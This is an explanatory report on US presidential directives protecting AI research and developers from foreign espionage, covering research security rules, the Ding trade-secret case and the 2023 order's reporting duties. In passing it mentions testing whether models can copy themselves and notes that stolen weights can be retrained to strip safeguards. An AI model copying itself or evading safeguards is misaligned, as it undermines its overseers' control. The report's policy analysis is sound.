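# United States executive directives on protecting the AI sector from foreign espionage

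## What foreign spies seek from AI developers and how a president directs agencies

Since 2021, US presidents have issued written instructions telling federal agencies to protect American artificial intelligence (AI) research, and the companies that carry it out, from foreign intelligence services. These instructions include executive orders, national security memoranda, a published action plan and a White House policy memo. "Executive directive" is the general term for any written instruction from the president or the White House to federal agencies.

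Most of the work is counterintelligence, which means detecting and stopping foreign spies. American counterintelligence developed around government secrets, which officials with security clearances keep on government networks. But many of the most valuable AI secrets are held by a few private frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These companies recruit from all over the world, use commercial networks and sell the public access to the models a spy would want. A president can order the FBI to warn them, but the president's power to give orders to the companies themselves depends largely on the laws Congress has passed.

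### What there is to steal, and how it leaves

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing them can take months of computing on many thousands of chips, but the finished files would fit on a few hard drives. Anyone who copies them can run the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Because running a large model at scale takes a lot of expensive hardware, stolen weights are most useful to those who already have a data center, as governments often do.

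Training methods are harder to define. They include the code and settings behind a training run, and the knowledge of which experiments failed, which can save a rival a lot of money. Employees carry much of this in their heads and take it with them when they change jobs, so it is often hard to tell a stolen method from ordinary professional experience. Training data is also valuable, especially examples that a company paid experts to write, as are records of what customers type into a model.

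Foreign spies also seek the designs of AI chips and of the data centers that link thousands of them into one machine. Officials sometimes use the term "critical nodes" for points in the AI supply chain whose disruption or compromise would do outsized damage. Specialized chips are an obvious candidate.

Hacking is the most familiar way to steal a developer's technology. The attackers need not be government employees. The U.S. Department of the Treasury imposed sanctions on Shanghai Heiying, a private cybersecurity company that had employed numerous hackers with Chinese state backing. That example is not specific to AI, but it shows why it can be hard to tell whether a state is behind an intrusion. Developers also face insider threats, the risk that someone with authorized access steals, leaks or sabotages. A foreign investor may get to see a start-up's technology in return for money. Research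 ties, such as joint projects and foreign recruitment programs for scientists, can transfer knowledge that American taxpayers funded, and the rules against this are known as research security. A rival can also query a public model millions of times and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and US officials call it adversarial when someone does it at scale against the owner's terms.

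### The Ding case

The best-documented theft from an American AI developer was by an insider and involved no model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its supercomputing data centers. In the spring of 2022, he began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. This method probably helped him, because he never had to move Google's original files. The government says he transferred 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, in about a year.

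Prosecutors based their case on 105 documents containing seven categories of trade secrets. Their expert witnesses testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer that Google had taken more than ten years to build, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The files covered Google's custom AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, its systems built on graphics processors, the networking cards that connect the machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one.

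While still employed by Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and then founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, jurors heard that he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. They also heard that in late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, which recruits people to bring their skills to China. That December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. His lawyers argued that he was a typical Silicon Valley founder preparing to leave his employer, and that he kept the notes to help him remember his work. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to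 anybody.

Ding faced four counts of trade secret theft when authorities arrested him in March 2024, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). A new indictment in February 2025 raised the total to fourteen, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each category of secret. Trade secret theft carries up to ten years in prison per count, and prosecutors do not have to show a link to a foreign government. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years per count, and prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an entity it controls. A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts in January 2026. A senior FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

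The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The government had argued to the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, when he uploaded them, but its evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October 2023. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer that Ding already had that intent in the spring. The December download came after the talent-plan application and might have shown intent at the time of a theft, but in his view prosecutors never presented it to the jury as a theft.

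The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent to help a foreign state. This is a problem for anyone hoping to deter spies through the courts, because a clumsy thief can still seriously harm a company.

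On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

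On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which targets foreigners involved in significant trade secret theft. According to ABC News, the other four were MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up program, and three entities linked to it. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) explains that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for an ownership stake. The department stated that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, the theft, and it did not have to persuade a jury that anyone intended to help Beijing. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

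The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that Google detected the copying, reported it and testified, but the material is still gone. Prosecution and sanctions come after a loss. Much of what presidents have asked of agencies since 2021 is meant to prevent such losses by warning companies and helping them secure their systems.

### The agencies

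The same few agencies appear in many directives. Most had some role in protecting companies before AI became a priority, and a directive usually expands that role or redirects it to a new target.

| Agency | Ordinary job in protecting companies |
|---|---|
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets their priorities and oversees warnings about foreign spying |
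| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigates espionage and trade secret theft inside the United States; its field offices brief companies and take their reports |
| National Security Agency | Intercepts foreign communications and publishes technical security advice; its AI Security Center works with industry on securing AI |
| Department of Homeland Security, with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issues alerts about hacking and helps companies that ask for it, mostly on a voluntary basis |
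| Department of Commerce, with its AI testing and standards center (CAISI) | Controls exports of sensitive technology; CAISI tests models and writes guidance |
| Department of Energy | Runs the national laboratories, which have their own counterintelligence staff and technical experts |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises the president and coordinates research policy across agencies; has no investigators of its own |

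CAISI was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and Commerce renamed it again in autumn 2026. The AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center that autumn. The Justice, State and Treasury departments also matter, mainly after a theft is discovered.

### The instruments

An executive order is the most formal way for a president to instruct these agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes the authority as an accepted and inherent part of the presidency. An order binds the departments and agencies under the president. It binds private parties only where the president has some further legal power over them, usually from a statute. For example, Treasury imposed the sanctions on Shanghai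 Heiying under an executive order that lets it freeze property. The government numbers executive orders and normally prints them in the Federal Register, its official daily journal.

A national security memorandum goes to the heads of the departments and agencies that deal with defense, intelligence and foreign affairs. Presidents label these memoranda differently. President Biden's memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024 was National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). President Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). A memorandum can bind the officials who receive it as fully as an executive order. Both have the force of law if they rest on proper authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014). A president may generally choose whichever form is convenient, though the choice may determine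 whether the text appears in the Federal Register. The White House can publish a memorandum on its website, release only part of it, or keep it secret.

An action plan, such as the AI Action Plan that the White House published on 23 July 2025, is weaker because it only recommends actions to agencies. An official who ignores a recommendation disobeys no order, though White House staff can urge the official to follow it and a later order can make it mandatory. A policy memo typically comes from the head of a White House office and sets out what the administration wants agencies to do under their existing powers. The White House used one in April 2026 to respond to foreign distillation of American models. Such a memo may be public or internal, and its influence depends on how strongly agency heads believe the president supports it.

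A directive typically sets a deadline by naming an official, a task and a number of days from signing, often with a list of other agencies to consult. The verb matters because "shall" leaves the official less room than "should consider". Missing a deadline brings no automatic penalty. Orders and memoranda usually end with clauses that make the work subject to existing law and available funds, and that deny outsiders any right to sue over it. In practice, White House staff enforce the deadlines, and they may have moved on to other work before a 180-day deadline arrives.

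Some directives also have a classified annex, which goes only to officials with the right clearance and is as binding on them as the public text. This makes a directive hard to judge from outside, because a task that seems to be missing may be in the annex.

An order remains in effect after the president who issued it leaves office. But a new president can revoke, change or replace it at once, according to *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, a Federation of American Scientists digest of Congressional Research Service publications. A single sentence in a new order is enough. Existing regulations are harder to undo because the agency generally has to repeat the formal rulemaking process. Revoking an order also doesn't erase finished reports or the experience staff have gained. A president may also leave an old order alone. Wilhelm, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, quotes a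 counselor to President George W. Bush who said of one order that future presidents would "have to repeal or live with" it. An order can also remain in effect while agencies stop working on it.

Assessing each directive therefore means establishing what it ordered, whether it survived, and what agencies did in response. The text usually shows what the president ordered, apart from anything in an annex. Survival is harder to determine, because a later president may revoke the order but keep the office it created, or keep the order and cut the office's staff. What agencies did is the hardest to establish. Many of the reports that presidents demand go to the White House and are never published, so the public evidence tends to be indirect, such as a new security guide, a budget line, or an official's testimony to Congress. Without such evidence, the agency may have done nothing or may have done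 the work in secret.

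## Research security rules for universities and national laboratories, 2021 to 2026

The longest-lasting of these directives covers publicly funded research rather than AI companies. On 14 January 2021, six days before leaving office, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), directing federal agencies to protect the research they support from "foreign government interference and exploitation". Agencies enforce it mainly through the terms of their grants. Universities that choose to take federal money must accept those terms, so Trump could impose these requirements on them without a new law.

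### From memorandum to grant conditions

Much of NSPM-33 is about disclosure. Trump gave the funding agencies twelve months to make researchers report ties that might divide their loyalties or their time. People who lead federally funded projects have to report their jobs, their appointments (even unpaid or honorary ones), all their research support, and any current or planned part in a foreign government's talent program. Agency officials who award the money and researchers in federal laboratories must report the same things. Peer reviewers and advisory panel members must report everything except their research support. Research support includes non-cash help, such as laboratory space or a visiting student whose salary someone else pays. A researcher who hides a tie can lose the grant or become ineligible for federal funding.

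Agencies also had a year to set rules on persistent identifiers, which are ID numbers that stay the same when a researcher changes name or employer. These numbers make it easier to check a grant application against, for example, a paper on which the applicant lists a second employer abroad.

NSPM-33 also requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science and engineering support to certify that they run a research security program. Trump wanted these programs to cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, insider threats and, where appropriate, export control training.

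Turning this into working rules took years. According to COGR, an association of research universities, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, by then under President Joe Biden, announced in August 2021 that it would write common guidance for the agencies. The office published the guidance on 4 January 2022, ten days before Trump's deadline for the disclosure rules. It covered disclosure, identifiers, security programs, penalties, and how agencies should share information about violators.

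Congress added to these rules in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which made research security training a legal condition of federal research awards and barred members of "malign" foreign talent programs from funded projects. Broadly, a program is malign if it has a sponsor in a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) and rewards researchers for actions such as transferring intellectual property without permission or concealing their membership.

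Universities received a final list of what a security program must contain in July 2024. *Guidelines for Research Security Programs at Covered Institutions* (Prabhakar, 2024), written by Biden's science adviser, named four elements: cybersecurity, foreign travel security, research security training and export control training. It did not list insider threats as a separate element, as Trump had, although BakerHostetler's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline*, a law firm's guide for universities, includes preparing for them under training.

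Agencies then had six months to submit their plans and six more to carry them out, and institutions had up to eighteen months after that to comply. On that schedule, the last deadlines fall around January 2027, five years later than Trump wanted. Each agency set its own start date, so a university with several sponsors has several deadlines. BakerHostetler warns that an inaccurate certification could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for federal money.

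Prabhakar told universities to follow a cybersecurity guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology within a year of its publication, but in September 2025 COGR still listed the cybersecurity standard as pending, along with the training module for foreign travel. Cybersecurity is probably the most important element for AI research, since the code and weights of a university's model are files on its network.

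### What the agencies require in 2026

Training is the most uniform part of the system. According to the University of South Alabama's *Federal Research Security Training*, one condensed online module meets the training requirements of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the departments of Energy, Defense and Agriculture. All of them except Agriculture want researchers to repeat it every twelve months. George Washington University's *Research Security Training* gives the requirement's start dates as 10 October 2025 for the NSF, 25 May 2026 for NIH and 5 August 2026 for NASA. NIH had first chosen January 2026 but withdrew its notice, according to North Dakota State University's *Federal Implementation of Research Security Policies*.

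The Energy Department applies its training rule to all its research and development awards, according to Lehigh University. The department decides in each funding announcement which people on a project are "covered individuals", meaning they must comply. George Washington University has everyone on an Energy Department project take the training, including students and volunteers.

Agencies differ more in how they review risk. Since October 2025 the NSF has checked proposals and existing awards for undisclosed ties and signs of foreign influence. Researchers must keep documents on their foreign appointments and funding in case the agency asks for them.

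The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has the most detailed public rules. Its reviewers use a grid to judge the key people on proposals for fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work that researchers ordinarily publish (Department of War, 2026). Some ties rule out funding, while others, if they date from the past five years, require the reviewer to agree on measures to reduce the risk.

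| Factor | Rules out funding | Requires measures to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programs | Active membership of a malign program | Past membership, or a co-author who is a member |
| Funding | Nothing | Money from a country or entity of concern |
| Patents | Nothing | Filing a patent on US-funded research in a country of concern before filing in the United States; sharing a patent with someone at a listed entity |
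| Entity lists | Research with a listed entity or its employees, or funding to or from one | Affiliation with a listed entity, or a co-author who has one |

"Listed" here refers to thirteen government lists. For fiscal year 2026, Congress barred Defense money for fundamental research with institutions on one of these lists, the Section 1286 list of foreign institutions that the Pentagon considers a risk to American research. The Pentagon added the other twelve under its own policies, which it based partly on NSPM-33.

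### Why NSPM-33 survived

NSPM-33 has outlasted two changes of president, probably in large part because of its history. Biden inherited the memorandum from Trump and had his own staff write the guidance, and Trump inherited four years of that work when he returned in 2025. Neither president had an obvious political reason to revoke it, and both administrations regarded Chinese exploitation of American research as a real problem.

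Universities did little to resist Biden's guidance. The AAU, an association of leading research universities, called it encouraging in *Valuing Both Open Scientific Inquiry and National Security*. One set of definitions and forms is easier to follow than a different set from every agency.

The CHIPS and Science Act may matter most for the future because it put the training rule and the ban on malign talent programs into statute, so revoking NSPM-33 would not end them. The $50 million threshold and the certification of security programs depend more on the memorandum. By 2026 agencies had also written these rules into application forms and award terms, which officials would have to revise one by one. The Pentagon's 2026 rules still cite its December 2022 memo on carrying out NSPM-33.

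### An AI project under the rules

These rules apply to AI research when the federal government funds it, but none is specific to AI. NSPM-33 does direct agencies to consider extra requirements for institutions that do federally funded work on critical and emerging technologies, and the government counts AI among them.

Suppose a university professor applies for an NSF grant to train language models with less computing power. A cloud company has given the professor free computing time, and a university in Shanghai has made the professor an honorary fellow. The professor must disclose both in the application, because free computing time counts as research support and the fellowship counts even though it is unpaid. The professor must also certify that they have completed research security training and do not belong to a malign talent program.

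The NSF then reviews the proposal under the Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST) framework, which St. Cloud State University's *Research and Sponsored Programs* describes as a way to evaluate security risks during the application process. If the professor left out the fellowship but mentioned it on a personal web page, this review might reveal it. After the award, the professor renews the talent program certification every year and updates the disclosures. If the university is above the $50 million threshold, its security program also applies, including training on foreign travel, which the 2024 guidelines require only once every six years.

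If the professor applied to the Pentagon instead, the outcome would depend largely on whether the Shanghai university was on one of the thirteen lists. If it was, a joint paper from three years ago would call for measures to reduce the risk, and a plan to do the new research with colleagues there would rule out the grant.

Even when everyone complies, the rules protect research only partly. The disclosure requirements concentrate on senior people, so the doctoral student who runs the training may never fill in a form. The professor will probably publish the method, and perhaps the model, and a laboratory in Shanghai can then download them. The rules can protect the work only before publication, when a hidden second employer might otherwise get the data and methods.

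Almost none of these rules apply if a professor takes an idea to a start-up with private investors. Prabhakar's guidelines cover universities, nonprofit research institutions and federally funded research centers. They encourage but do not require agencies to ask for similar measures from other recipients above the funding threshold, which could include a company with large federal research contracts. Researchers at companies must still disclose their ties if they lead federally funded projects.

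A frontier developer that trains its models with its own money has no duties under these rules. Linwei Ding was an engineer working on Google's own systems, so the rules did not require him to disclose his application to the Shanghai talent plan, and NSPM-33 gave no agency a reason to ask about it. He would have had to disclose the application if he had been leading a federally funded project.

### National laboratories and the Genesis Mission

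Agencies can control access to the government's own laboratories as well as their funding. In NSPM-33, Trump told agency heads to track access to federal research facilities, vet foreign visitors and host them securely, and evaluate partnerships with outsiders. He set no nationality test and left the details to each agency, so the limits on foreign researchers can differ between laboratories. He also told agencies to ban their employees from foreign talent programs, but let them decide whether to extend the ban to contractors. That choice matters at the Energy Department because contractors employ most of the staff at its national laboratories.

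AI has made access to these laboratories more valuable. On 24 November 2025 Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an order that tells the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, federal scientific datasets and AI models into a single research platform. Universities and companies are supposed to use it alongside government scientists. Someone who gained access under false pretenses could reach far more than one project's files.

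The order leaves security largely to the secretary of energy. The secretary must run the platform in line with federal cybersecurity, classification and supply chain standards, and must impose "uniform and stringent" rules, including compliance with export controls, on outside collaborators who use its data, models or computers. The secretary must also set up procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users, and clear policies on trade secrets and other intellectual property. At the same time, the president's science adviser is to look for opportunities to work with scientists abroad.

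The order does not define the highest standards of vetting or set a deadline for the vetting procedures, so the department could meet every deadline in the order and still have weak vetting. The deadlines it does set include several for building the platform. The secretary had 120 days to plan how to bring in outside datasets, with suitable cybersecurity measures, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version. An annual report to the president must cover users, partnerships and scientific results, but it need not include how many applicants failed vetting or whether anyone misused their access.

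NSPM-33 counts any project that uses government equipment or facilities as government-supported research, which would include a company's work on the Genesis platform even if the company paid for it. But the memorandum's disclosure duties apply to people who receive federal research money or work at a federal laboratory, so an outside user with private funding might be exempt. The Genesis vetting would then be the main safeguard.

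### The 2026 audits

In 2026 the Trump administration went beyond asking universities about their foreign ties and demanded that they end problematic ones. On 23 July the Pentagon published a new Section 1286 list of 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk. In August it ordered 30 American universities to review their academic, financial and research ties with listed entities and with groups connected to rebranded Confucius Institutes, the Chinese government's language and culture centers. Fortune (2026) reported that the universities had two weeks to finish the review and end any problematic arrangements or risk losing funding.

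In October the Pentagon announced that all 30 audited universities had dealt with the relationships in question. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some were precautionary and involved entities that were not on the list. The department praised seven universities, including Penn State, the University of Texas at Austin and Virginia Tech, for doing more than the minimum.

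These are the clearest compliance figures from the research security effort, but they rest on reviews that the universities carried out themselves under threat of losing money. The Pentagon then announced the total, which does not show how many of the relationships involved AI or whether any had led to leaks. Higher education groups opposed the exercise, according to The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026).

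Other evidence suggests that ties to listed entities extend beyond those 30 universities. In July, CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* reported, based on records, that universities were taking millions of dollars from entities on US government watch lists. It is harder to judge how well the Pentagon has protected the research it funds, because the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025), which examined the question, contains classified information.

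### Open research and the NSF ban

Scientists have worried from early on that research security rules would drive away the people and partnerships that make American research strong. FABBS (2024), a federation of behavioral and brain science associations, reported scientists' concern about unintended effects of the July 2024 guidelines on international partnerships. The worry is understandable in AI because good researchers can usually choose between countries. A researcher with a Chinese degree and a dozen Chinese co-authors might reasonably prefer a country where that history does not trigger a security review.

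The dispute became much sharper on 8 July 2026, when the NSF announced in *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* that it would stop funding any research with entities on US restricted-party lists. Senior researchers on an NSF grant would also have to give up any position at a listed entity, and any support from one, while the grant lasted. Until then, the NSF had decided such cases one at a time, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). The NSF had concluded that measures to reduce the risk were not enough, and it wanted to match the Pentagon's approach. If the university was on a list, the professor with the Shanghai fellowship would have to choose between the fellowship and the grant.

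The notice covers only listed entities, so the ban's reach would depend on the lists, which the government can add to at any time. *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026), a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, described the ban more broadly, as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions and their employees.

The ban was part of a wider rewrite of the NSF's grant rules, which drew more than 3,000 comments. The University of California urged the agency not to adopt the draft as it stood, and the American Council on Education (2026) objected to its expanded limits on foreign collaboration. The NSF published a revised draft on 28 October. In *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), FASEB thanked the agency for tying the ban to specific government lists and for protecting open international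 conferences and exchanges. On 4 December, McKenzie's *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (2026) reported that other research groups had warned that even the softened version could discourage collaborations that benefit the United States. The NSF still intends to introduce the ban during fiscal year 2027, which began in October.

Defenders of research security reply that openness was already being abused. Prabhakar argued that China had exploited research collaboration to advance its military, and that universities had to be the first line of defense. She also told agencies not to discriminate by national origin and to keep attracting foreign talent. The Pentagon's rules partly accommodate this by requiring no special measures for a collaboration that raises none of the listed concerns, and by barring reviewers from rejecting a proposal just because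 of a co-author. Universities say they have already done a great deal. The AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026) asked Congress to avoid new requirements that duplicate existing ones or do more harm than good.

The defenders' reply is more convincing for disclosure than for the bans. An agency can leave a harmless partnership alone after learning about it, but a ban ends the partnership whatever the research is about. If the researchers plan to publish their AI work anyway, a ban would mostly delay when a listed university learns the results, and the American side would lose a collaborator. The case for a ban is stronger where the partners would share unpublished methods, or computing power that the listed university could not get at home.

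## The October 2023 executive order and mandatory reports on model security

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they were protecting those models. Because grant conditions do not bind frontier developers that train models with their own money, Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to reach them. The DPA is a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry in the interest of national defense. The order also covered privacy, discrimination and the government's own use of AI, and it commissioned the memorandum later known as NSM-25.

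### What companies had to report

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from any company that was developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, works in a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks include automated hacking and helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards, which makes sense where theft is the concern because a thief could remove them.

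Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, including the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting the integrity of training against "sophisticated threats". Integrity covers sabotage, such as tampering with the training data, as well as theft.

Companies also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and how they were being protected. Ownership and possession can differ because a cloud company may hold a copy of a customer's weights, and each extra copy is another that spies could try to steal.

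The last subject was red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Companies had to report the results of tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had 270 days to write it. Until it was ready, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy itself.

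A separate clause required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

These were all reporting duties, and section 4.2 set no minimum standard of security. A company that kept its weights on a poorly guarded server could have complied by reporting that. The section gave Commerce no power to demand better protection or halt a training run. The DPA does provide for criminal penalties, as the law professor Rozenshtein notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), but here a company would have risked them by refusing to answer, however good its security was. Biden separately told NIST to write guidance on developing such models securely, which NIST published in July 2024 as voluntary guidance.

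The reporting requirements also would not have covered much of what Linwei Ding took from Google. He copied designs for chips and data-center systems, while the order required companies to report how they protected training runs and model weights. For computing clusters, companies had to report only location and computing power.

### Which models and clusters counted

Biden told Commerce to define the technical thresholds after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence. Until it did so, the order supplied its own, which count the individual arithmetic operations that a computer performs:

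| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

Suppose a company trains a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the run needs 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is 20 percent above the reporting threshold of 10^26. With 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, the company can perform 10^19 operations per second. The run then takes about 139 days and crosses the threshold on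 day 116. The company would have had to report well before that, because the duty also covered planned training.

The cluster in this example falls below the order's threshold for clusters. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives an H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Real training never reaches that speed, but the order counts theoretical capacity. On that basis, 25,000 chips can perform about 5 × 10^19 operations per second, half the limit, and the company would need just over 50,000 chips to reach it.

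In its Federal Register notice (2024), Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds, and said the threshold for models was higher than all or virtually all models then in use. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to computing thresholds. They are easy to check, but they measure only how much computing went into a model, and a spy might well prefer a model built with less computing and better methods.

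### What Commerce did

The Commerce Department met two of its four deadlines and missed the other two by one day and four days. The Biden administration proposed but never finalized the two rules that would have made the system permanent.

| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports from developers and cluster owners | 28 January 2024 | Mandatory survey of developers on 26 January 2024 |
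| Propose that cloud providers report foreign training runs | 28 January 2024 | Proposed rule published on 29 January 2024 |
| Propose identity checks on customers of foreign cloud resellers | 27 April 2024 | Included in the same proposal, three months early |
| Report to the president on open weights | 26 July 2024 | Published on 30 July 2024 |
| Make developers' reports a regular duty | None | Proposed rule published on 11 September 2024 |

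The January survey went to companies that Commerce had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. A company that owned a huge cluster but built no models may not have received it. Commerce announced on social media that companies were now reporting "vital information", especially safety test results. It gave no further public details for months, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 legal research memo.

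Outsiders still cannot tell how well the companies were protecting their weights. The DPA bars the government from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. Confidentiality was sensible, since a list of each developer's defenses would help a foreign intelligence service. But section 4.2 did not require Commerce to pass the reports to the FBI or the National Security Agency, the agencies best placed to compare a company's defenses with what foreign spies were doing.

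The September proposal came from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. Companies would have emailed the bureau every quarter about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions on the same subjects as Biden's order. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

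The bureau also changed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum speed of the links to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data center. It excluded the speed gain from "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and roughly doubles a chip's advertised speed. Nvidia's figure for the H100 includes that gain, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of those chips to count, instead of 50,000.

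The period for public comment closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the instruction on which the rule was based. Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule or formally withdrawn it. The department's power to survey companies comes from the DPA and an older executive order, so it could have kept asking developers about their security without Biden's order.

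### Foreign cloud customers and open weights

Section 4.2 also dealt with American cloud companies, because a spy who steals model weights but has no data center can rent one to run them. For this part, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents power over foreign transactions once they have declared a national emergency. President Obama had declared one over malicious hacking in 2015.

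The idea of checking customers' identities came from Trump, who ordered Commerce to propose such rules on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. Commerce took three years to do so, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined his instruction with Biden's. The proposal would have required cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do, and would have let the government restrict access for malicious users.

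Providers would also have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that could result in training a large model with potential uses in hacking. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider would have counted as knowing about such a training run if it was aware that one was highly probable, and willful blindness could be evidence of that awareness.

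However, Biden's interim definition covered a foreign training run only if it both used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above the threshold. A foreign customer could have rented the 25,000 chips in the example above and trained the same model without triggering a report. The identity check would still have applied, but it would have caught only customers who could not produce convincing papers, and front companies are a familiar way around such checks. In AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

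Biden also asked Commerce to study models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A foreign government doesn't need to steal these models, because it can download a copy. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended against restricting open weights for the time being, and said the government should build up its ability to monitor the risks in case restrictions became necessary. The government's decision to let some developers publish their weights is compatible with section 4.2, which had other companies describe how they guarded theirs, as long as the open models are clearly less capable than the closed ones.

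### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Biden did not specify which part of the DPA he was using. LawAI concluded that he was relying mainly on section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer the act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce has mostly used it for one-time surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

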